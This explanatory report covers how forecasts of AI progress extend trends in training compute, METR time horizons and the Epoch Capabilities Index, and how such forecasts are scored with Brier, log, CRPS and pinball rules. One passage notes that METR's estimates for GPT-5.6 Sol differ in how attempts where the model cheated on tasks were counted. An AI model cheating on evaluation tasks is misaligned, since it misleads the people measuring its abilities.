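# Scoring AI capability forecasts that extend trends and leave out deliberate intervention

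## What does an AI trend forecast assume?

An AI trend forecast takes a quantity that has grown at a steady rate, fits a curve to its past values and extends the curve to predict future ones. The best-known example of this method, called trend extrapolation, in technology is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. The pattern held for more than 50 years, according to an April 2026 article in The Indian Express. The article is about a newer chart of the same kind, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. AI researchers and Wall Street investors study that chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down. Beth Barnes, who runs the organization that makes it, told the newspaper she was not sure how long the trend would continue.

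A trend can end because money, chips or ideas run short, or because people decide to end it, for example when a government restricts large training runs or a company holds back a model. Many AI forecasts leave out such decisions, often with no mention of the omission, which makes the forecasts hard to judge afterwards.

### Three quantities that forecasters extend

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often don't disclose it, so outsiders estimate it. One method multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens of text it trained on (word fragments) and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, that gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time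 and the speed they actually reached. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the compute behind leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025. They give a doubling time (the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double) of six to ten months. Compute appeals to forecasters because its growth follows from hardware economics, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND. But compute is only an input to a model and doesn't measure what the model can do.

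METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the Berkeley nonprofit that Barnes runs, measures ability more directly. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, hired professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out a shell script from four file names; a harder one, speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code, took eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length, t. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

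p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not how long an AI can work unattended, though people often read it that way. In a January note (METR 2026), one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor a model can replace at a 50% success rate.

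The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score per model. The best models score close to full marks on most benchmarks within a few years, so it is hard to draw a long trend from any one of them. To combine benchmarks, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model each score as σ(α(c − d)), where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. They find the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, this puts old and new models on one scale. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set it relative to an old benchmark called WinoGrande; the public index uses a rescaled version. On the paper's scale,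 the best models' capability rose linearly by about 0.55 units a year. Capability scores also track the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely (R² of 0.85), so this linear trend corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, with a doubling every four to five months.

### The line and its crossing date

For compute and time horizon the usual model is an exponential. If the quantity stands at H0 on a starting date t0, and D is the doubling time, then

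H(t) = H0 · 2^((t − t0)/D)

After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after two it has quadrupled. A forecaster who wants a date sets H(t) equal to some threshold H* and solves for t:

t* = t0 + D · log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying by D converts that number to days. The ECI calculation is simpler because the forecaster only divides the remaining points by the points gained per year.

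Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of 167 hours, a month of human working time, partly because new employees start to produce value after about that long. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. METR (2026), the January release of the larger task suite Time Horizon 1.1, estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The threshold is 13.9 times the starting value, so reaching it takes log2(13.9), or about 3.8, doublings. At 131 days each, they would take about 498 days from early February 2026, ending in June 2027.

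That date is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. It changes a lot if the doubling time changes, and METR revises the inputs. In March 2026, METR (2026) described fixing a modeling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. The 131-day doubling time was estimated before that fix.

### Four assumptions inside the line

The formula contains a level, a rate and a date. The June 2027 forecast also assumes that the inputs keep growing, the measure keeps its meaning, the curve keeps its shape, and nobody deliberately intervenes.

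AI progress has depended on fast-growing inputs of chips, money and researchers. Kwa and colleagues were unsure whether compute could grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years, but they expected better algorithms to make up part of any shortfall. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, algorithmic progress would add about 0.3 capability units a year with training compute held fixed, a little over half of the total. A freeze in compute would therefore roughly halve the slope, provided that researchers still had enough chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms. But the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the result could be anything from a near-halt to a slowdown that few people would notice.

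Time horizon can become a poor measure of progress even while its trend continues upward. The trend treats each doubling as the same amount of progress, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doublings are not quite equal. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a model that allows a nonlinear relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They see no reason in advance to expect the roughly linear relation to hold for tasks longer than the current ones. The worked example depends on such tasks. METR warned that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite could not give reliable values above 16 hours, and the example's threshold is ten times that.

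Changing the task suite helps, but it also changes what is measured. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different trend. METR revised the suite again in November 2026, adopting much longer and more open-ended tasks. It described the revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week. Results were poorer on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's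 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark line implies, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. If he is right, the line could reach 167 hours on schedule and still mislead anyone who read it as a forecast about a month of ordinary work.

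METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because no slowdown has appeared so far. That is a fair reason for choosing a fit but weak evidence about the future, since the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, as METR points out. The curve could also bend upward. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do every task human experts can do would have an infinite time horizon, so if anyone builds one, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Ho and colleagues found a milder upward bend in their data, where the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69 around April 2024.

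There may have been another acceleration since. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR does not think faster growth in compute was the cause, and that it estimates, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in development accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The finding still shows why assuming steady inputs is different from assuming a steady curve.

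The fourth assumption is about what people choose to do, and forecasters often leave it unstated. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues list factors that could change the slope of their trend, including training for longer chains of action, limits on compute, and the automation of AI research. Ho and colleagues, who call their own extrapolation naive, warn of a slowdown in compute and a speed-up from AI-driven research. Neither list includes a decision to slow down. That was easy to leave out in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 the prospect of slowing AI development had become front-page news in the United States, as Nguyen and Fithian remark, and a forecast that didn't mention it had become harder to interpret.

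### Forecasts with and without intervention

A deliberate intervention is a decision by a government, a laboratory or a group of them to slow, stop or redirect AI development. A treaty that caps compute counts because of its purpose, whereas if compute stops growing because investors lose patience, the forecast's assumption about inputs has failed, even though the effect on the trend might look identical. A fitted trend already reflects any restraint that governments and laboratories exercised during the period it covers, so extending it assumes that they add nothing substantial.

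Two kinds of forecast follow. A no-intervention forecast is a forecast of what happens if no substantial deliberate intervention is made. An unconditional forecast is a forecast of what will actually happen, with the chance of intervention included. Consider the sentence "By the end of 2028, a publicly available AI model will have a 50% time horizon of at least one working month." A forecaster might give it 80% if nobody intervenes. Suppose she also sees a 30% chance of a substantial intervention, and would give the sentence only 20% in that case. Her unconditional probability is then

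0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62

Both numbers are hers, and they do not conflict. Anyone who quotes the 80% as her view of 2028 has misreported her by 18 points. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

Published forecasts seldom come with both numbers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings on Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps less than a year away. He adds that people could stop the laboratories, or the laboratories could choose to stop. The extrapolation is a no-intervention forecast. To make it unconditional, he would need to estimate how likely each kind of stop is and how much delay it would cause. Some forecasters do state their condition. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, did so in 2026.

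### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

A scenario is a detailed account of how events could unfold, and its author need only think it plausible and worth preparing for. A forecast gives a probability, or a range of dates with probabilities, for a claim that will turn out true or false. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level or better) more like the scenarios defense planners use, and to prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are. They also want forecasts to address conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. In practice the two overlap. Naam compares both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data, which is fair to a scenario only to the extent that its authors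 meant its dates as predictions.

A target is a level or date that someone intends to reach, so missing it does not show that anyone made a bad prediction. Trend lines can become targets. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the higher time horizon, and that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into chips and data centers in the hope of keeping METR's trend line rising.

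## How is a forecast of a number or a date scored?

To score a forecast is to put a number on how far it lay from what happened. For a yes-or-no claim the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The forecaster who gave a 62% chance of a public model with a one-month time horizon by the end of 2028 scores 0.14 if such a model appears by then and 0.38 if none does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

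Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference |p − o| is not proper, because its expected value, q + p(1 − 2q), falls as p rises whenever q is above one half. Someone who believes 70% would therefore do best to say 100%.

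The leftover q(1 − q) also makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on a question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. It is also proper, because the expected score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest when p equals q. The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of −4.6. If she had said 99.9%, her Brier score would have been only slightly worse, at 0.998, but her log score would have dropped to −6.9. At 100%, her log score would have been minus infinity.

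Other proper rules can rank the same people differently. Nguyen and Fithian, who used scoring rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons, rely on a 1989 result by Schervish to check whether the choice of rule matters. Every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, one for each level between 0 and 1. At level 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for a forecast above 80% on something that failed and 0.2 for a forecast below 80% on something that succeeded. A forecaster who is penalized less at every level wins under every proper rule. If one forecaster is penalized less at some levels and more at others, the winner depends on the rule.

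### From probabilities to numbers

A forecast of a time horizon is a whole distribution, in which F(x) is the probability of a value of x or less. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats it as a yes-or-no forecast at every threshold x and adds up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The sum is proper because the Brier score is proper at each threshold. If a forecaster names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome. The log score for a number is ln f(y), where f(y) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome, so the rest of the curve doesn't affect the score.

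Many forecasters publish only a few percentiles, and the quantile score, also called the pinball score, suits those. If x is the stated quantile at level τ, then

pinball score = τ(y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y < x

For a forecast x of the 90th percentile, the pinball score gives a penalty of 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above x and 0.1 for each unit it is below. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster sees a 10% chance of an outcome above x, so her best answer is her true 90th percentile. Averaging the pinball score over all percentile levels and doubling it gives the CRPS.

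An invented example shows how the rules work. Ana and Ben both forecast the time horizon of an upcoming model, each with a median of 8 hours. Each draws a bell curve on a log2 scale, where one step is one doubling. Ana's standard deviation is 1 doubling, so she puts about two thirds of her probability between 4 and 16 hours. Ben's is 0.25 doublings, so he puts the same share between 6.7 and 9.5 hours. METR then reports a time horizon of 12 hours.

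On the log2 scale the median is 3 and the outcome is 3.585. Both medians miss by 0.585 doublings, which is z = 0.585 standard deviations for Ana and z = 2.34 for Ben. For a bell curve the CRPS integral works out to

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where σ is the standard deviation, φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) the area to its left. The middle row of the table gives the results, and the other rows show what would have happened had METR reported 8 or 16 hours.

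| Outcome | CRPS, Ana | CRPS, Ben | Log score, Ana | Log score, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| 12 hours | 0.37 | 0.45 | −1.09 | −2.27 |
| 16 hours | 0.60 | 0.86 | −1.42 | −7.53 |

Ben's confidence gives him a better score than Ana if the outcome is near 8 hours, but she overtakes him under both rules at a little under 11 hours. Past that point, his CRPS grows roughly in proportion to his error, while his log score worsens with the square of it. Metaculus likewise found that overconfident forecasts on its own AI questions hurt log scores more than CRPS. If Ben had mixed his curve with Ana's, giving hers a weight of 10%, his log score at 16 hours would have been −3.70 instead of −7.53, and his log score at 8 hours would have been only 0.08 lower.

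The log score depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the actual outcome, so it gives no credit for a near miss. Under CRPS, probability placed on 11 hours earns some credit when the answer is 12. A Metaculus researcher, discussing the platform's analysis, said that rules like the log score are more appealing in theory but probably add noise in practice.

### Hours or doublings

CRPS depends on the units. Suppose METR had reported 5.5 hours instead. The same forecasts would give Ana the better score in doublings (0.35 against Ben's 0.40) but Ben the better score in hours (1.84 against Ana's 1.88). The doubling from 8 to 16 hours spans eight hours and the one from 4 to 8 spans only four, so measuring in hours increases the penalty for the probability Ana spread over long horizons.

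The effect grows when a score averages over models of very different ability. Suppose Carla predicts 2 hours for a model that METR measures at 1 hour, and gets a 16-hour model exactly right. Dev gets the 1-hour model right and predicts 14 hours for the 16-hour one. Carla's total error is 1 hour and Dev's is 2, so Carla scores better. Measured in doublings, Carla's error is 1 and Dev's is 0.19, so Dev scores better.

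Log-score comparisons don't have this problem. For the 12-hour outcome, converting from doublings to hours lowers both Ana's and Ben's log scores by 2.12, so the gap between them doesn't change.

Doublings are the natural unit for scoring a trend forecast, because the fitted line is straight on that scale and a factor-of-two miss gets the same penalty at ten minutes as at ten hours. Nguyen and Fithian found, however, that some doublings represent much less added difficulty than others, so the unit isn't neutral. Metaculus instead rescales each question so that its range runs from 0 to 1. A two-hour miss is then penalized ten times as much on a question with a ten-hour range as on one with a hundred-hour range, so whoever sets the range has some influence over the average score. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* recommends choosing the scoring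 method before any data come in, because afterwards one can usually find a method that favors the preferred result.

### Baselines, calibration and luck

A CRPS of 0.37 means little until there is something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the baseline has 0. In its analysis of AI questions, Metaculus used a constant 50% as the baseline for yes-or-no questions and a flat distribution over the allowed range for numerical ones. Those baselines are easy to beat when a quantity has doubled every few months for years, and a forecast that continues the trend is a harder baseline.

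Ana's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A no-change baseline of 6 hours misses by one doubling. A trend baseline with METR's 131-day doubling time predicts about 0.46 doublings in two months, or roughly 8.2 hours, and misses by 0.54 doublings. Ana's CRPS of 0.37 gives her a skill of 63% against the no-change baseline and 32% against the trend.

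Even the 32% overstates Ana's skill, because the trend was scored as a single number with no range around it. If the trend has the same standard deviation as Ana's forecast, one doubling, its CRPS falls to 0.35 and Ana's skill drops to about −5%. A fair trend baseline needs a spread, preferably one based on the trend's past errors.

The timing of a forecast also matters, since a prediction made the day before METR publishes is easier than one made a year ahead. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the life of the question, so a prediction that stood for two months counts twice as much as one that stood for one month.

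Calibration is a separate check. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if outcomes exceed her 90th percentile about one time in ten. The 12-hour outcome was at Ana's 72nd percentile and Ben's 99th. One result like that proves little about Ben, but several would show that his ranges are too narrow. A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Someone who always gives the historical base rate may be well calibrated but never separates likely events from unlikely ones.

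Luck affects all of these figures more than most people expect. Metaculus simulated outcomes for its 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the Brier score was still worse than 0.207, the community's actual score.

That simulation let each question resolve independently, which AI questions seldom do. An unexpectedly strong model can push up the record time horizon, the ECI and a dozen benchmark scores in the same week, and a single pause by governments could hold all of them below trend. If n questions have an average correlation of r, their mean score is about as informative as that of

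n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 amount to 1.9. A forecaster who "got 18 out of 20 right" on AI progress in one year may have been right about one or two things.

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records* proposes weighting questions to allow for this. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a horizon will pass 8, 16 or 32 hours, each gets a weight of log2(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three such questions count as 1.5 and sixty-four count as about six. The formula is a judgment call, as the post says, and it can change results a good deal. On a leaderboard of AI forecasting programs, it moved one program that had answered more than 100 questions from 18th place to 36th.

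METR's measurements have the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts by one AI at one task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. Results on related tasks also tend to be similar, so Nguyen and Fithian base their confidence intervals on 79 task families rather than the 228 tasks.

### Dates that have not arrived

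Unlike a forecast of a level on a fixed day, a forecast of when something will happen may have no outcome to score it against for years, or ever. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, an observer at that point knows only that its date is later than 2026. Statisticians call such a date right-censored.

That is still enough for a partial score if the forecaster gave a distribution. Suppose Carla and Dev both give 50% to a one-month time horizon by the end of 2030. Carla gives 5% to reaching it by the end of 2026 and 13% by the end of 2027, while Dev gives 20% and 32%. If 2026 ends without it, each forecaster's log score so far is the logarithm of the probability they gave to "not yet", which is ln 0.95, or −0.05, for Carla and ln 0.80, or −0.22, for Dev. A partial CRPS adds up F(t)² over the dates that have passed.

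Suppose the event then comes in 2027, a year to which Carla gave 8% and Dev 12%. Carla adds ln(0.08/0.95), or −2.47, to her interim score, and Dev adds ln(0.12/0.80), or −1.90, to his. Their totals are ln 0.08, or −2.53, and ln 0.12, or −2.12. An interim log score therefore never needs revising, because each later year only adds a term to it.

Until the event happens, interim scores can only reward forecasters who expected it late. Someone who is sure it will never happen has a perfect record every year until it does. If forecasters with long timelines lead in 2026, that is real evidence against those who put much probability on 2025 and 2026, but very little evidence about 2029. The arithmetic also depends on the cutoff being unrelated to how close the event was, which is true of a fixed calendar date but not of a government halting development because the milestone looks near.

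A median stated alone is much harder to evaluate. "My median is the end of 2030" gives the event a 50% chance of happening by that date, so its Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not it does. Nobody can give the forecast an interim score in 2026 either, because Carla's 5% and Dev's 20% both fit the same median. Once the event has happened, the median can be scored by its distance from the true date, but that score doesn't measure the forecaster's confidence. Ana and Ben both have a pinball score of 0.29 at the median, but their 90th percentiles, 19.4 hours and 10.0 hours, score 0.07 and 0.24 respectively.

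A date forecast that others can score needs several percentiles and a probability that the event falls outside the range. Metaculus collects this probability by letting forecasters place some of their forecast beyond the last date on the scale.

### Outcomes that are only bounds

The outcome is sometimes still unclear when the forecast date arrives. In May 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", the limit of what its task suite could reliably measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported this as "roughly 16 hours", along with METR's warning about noise. A forecast of 40 hours would be far too high if the true value were about 16, but it is consistent with a lower bound of 16.

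The partial scores for dates also apply here. If Ana and Ben had forecast this model, each would receive the logarithm of the probability they gave to 16 hours or more. Ana gave that 16%, for a score of −1.84, and Ben gave it about 1 in 32,000, for −10.4. The partial CRPS, which adds up only the thresholds below 16 hours, would be 0.60 for Ana and 0.86 for Ben. A yes-or-no question about "more than 12 hours" would resolve as yes, but one about "more than 24 hours" could not be resolved.

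METR's estimates are also imprecise below the ceiling. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Ben wins comfortably on both rules at 8 hours and loses by a wide margin at 20, so one task could decide who was the better forecaster. If 5 to 66 hours is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is nearly one doubling. Ben claimed about four times the precision that METR claims for its own measurement. Anyone forecasting a published number should widen the range to include the noise in that number.

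Later corrections to an outcome can also change a score. Becker recalled the Opus 4.6 estimate as about 14.5 hours, while Lee reports 12. The 17% drop is consistent with the March 2026 modeling fix, which METR says affected recent models more than early ones. Changing the outcome from 14.5 hours to 12 raises Ben's log score from −5.42 to −2.27.

A question also has to specify which horizon it means. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. If a question asks only for "METR's estimate" of that model, all three values are defensible answers, and if the threshold falls between them, whoever runs the question has to choose which one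 to use.

The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 suite reduce the ceiling problem, but timing people directly on tasks that long is expensive. Lee estimates that paying one programmer to complete one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find someone willing to do it.

The new suite may not replace the old values for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier values. METR said it left out the rest because some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that runs them, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. A question written in the summer of 2026 about the old suite should resolve on the old suite, lower bound included, unless its text names a successor. Question writers can prevent most such disputes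 by specifying the success rate, the version of the suite, the treatment of cheating and the day they will read the number.

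## How well have forecasts of training compute done?

Training compute has the longest record of forecasts to check of the three quantities in this report. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The doubling time had been about two years between 1959 and 2012. The faster growth began with AlexNet, an image classifier that trained on two graphics cards for less than a week. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

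### Extending the 2018 line

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the line starts at 1.61 × 10^23 FLOP. It can end at Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

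doublings on the line = 93 / 3.4 = 27.35

forecast = 1.61 × 10^23 × 2^27.35 = 2.75 × 10^31 FLOP

overshoot = 2.75 × 10^31 / 5 × 10^26 = 55,000

The trend line overshoots by nearly five orders of magnitude. The compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 3,100, which is 11.6 doublings, or one every eight months, instead of the projected 27.35 doublings.

Part of the error comes from the starting point. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) uses the same doubling time, but its trend line is at 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Extended back to October 2017, the line is at about 36 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used about fifty times that much. A forecast that starts from a record-breaking run carries that run's excess over the trend into every later date. The table shows how many times too high each line was.

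| Largest known run | Training compute (FLOP) | Line from AlphaGo Zero | Lohn and Musser's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 280 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4,400 | 84 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 55,000 | 1,100 |

A 2017 forecast that no training run would ever use more compute than AlphaGo Zero would have missed Grok 4 by 11.6 doublings. The trend line extended from AlphaGo Zero missed by 15.8 doublings, a skill of −36% against that no-change baseline. Lohn and Musser's lower line missed by 10.1, a skill of 13%. A forecast using the old two-year doubling time would have missed by 7.7, less than either line.

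OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. It expected cost to limit growth eventually, but it gave no date or probability and never forecast that the line would run to 2025. But Carey quotes Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, telling a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology. By mid-2023, even the lower line was 84 times higher than GPT-4, the largest known training run. If Brockman had given his claim an 80% probability, his Brier score would be 0.64.

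### The forecasters who expected a break

Within weeks of the trend's publication, Carey doubted that it could last, because of its cost. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold in little more than a year. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Starting from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, he calculated that companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 or 6. Chips a thousand times cheaper would add only 3 or 4 years.

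Carey called these upper bounds and allowed that growth might stop sooner, as it did. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero 31 months earlier. The trend implied nine doublings in that time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. That is one fortieth of Carey's limit for a company, more than two years after companies would have reached it on that trend. His bound was correct but too loose to predict when growth would slow.

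Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), redid the calculation with cloud prices. A petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on Google's chips. At that price, the largest training run on the trend line would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later.

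CSET's *AI and Compute* also considered the supply of chips as a limit. It estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. By December 2025, a single training run on the trend line would need every chip in every data center for three years. If the report had undercounted the chips tenfold, that date would slip by only about 11 months, because compute on the trend line doubles every 3.4 months. The argument is strong because the estimates of prices and chips could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion that the trend would soon break.

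They expected the trend to break well before 2026 and suspected it already had, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend line predicted. They were right about the break but underestimated how much compute would grow afterward. They thought future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, but the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

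Lohn and Musser's most accurate forecast came from OpenAI's equations for the compute that a language model of a given size needs, not from the trend line. They concluded that GPT-4 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4 works out to 243,000. The forecast may have been this close partly by luck, since they had assumed a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size.

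Open Philanthropy (2023) found that the Metaculus community had also overestimated progress on compute questions, while underestimating it on benchmarks. Those compute questions were about chip prices and supercomputers, not training runs.

### The slower trend

A larger set of models, covering 2012 to 2022, gives a lower growth rate, with training compute doubling every 5.7 months, compared with 3.4 months in OpenAI's estimate. Either the extra years or separating the very largest models from the rest is enough to explain the difference.

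Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth since 2020 at 5x a year (90% interval 4x to 6x), a doubling every 5.2 months. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at 5x a year gives 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, or 1.8 times Grok 4's estimated compute. The 2018 rate gives 13 times Grok 4's estimate. Epoch's fit includes both models, which makes this an easy test, but an error of less than one doubling over 28 months is a large improvement on the 2018 rate.

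The trend describes the largest training runs, however, and the best models no longer always come from those runs. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 at around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

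Epoch's explanation is that developers changed their training method. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, then refine it in post-training. Until 2024, they usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

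Like GPT-5, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs kept growing 5x a year. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any other model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A forecaster who extended the 5x trend in 2023 would have been nearly right about the largest run in 2025 but would have overestimated how much compute the best models needed.

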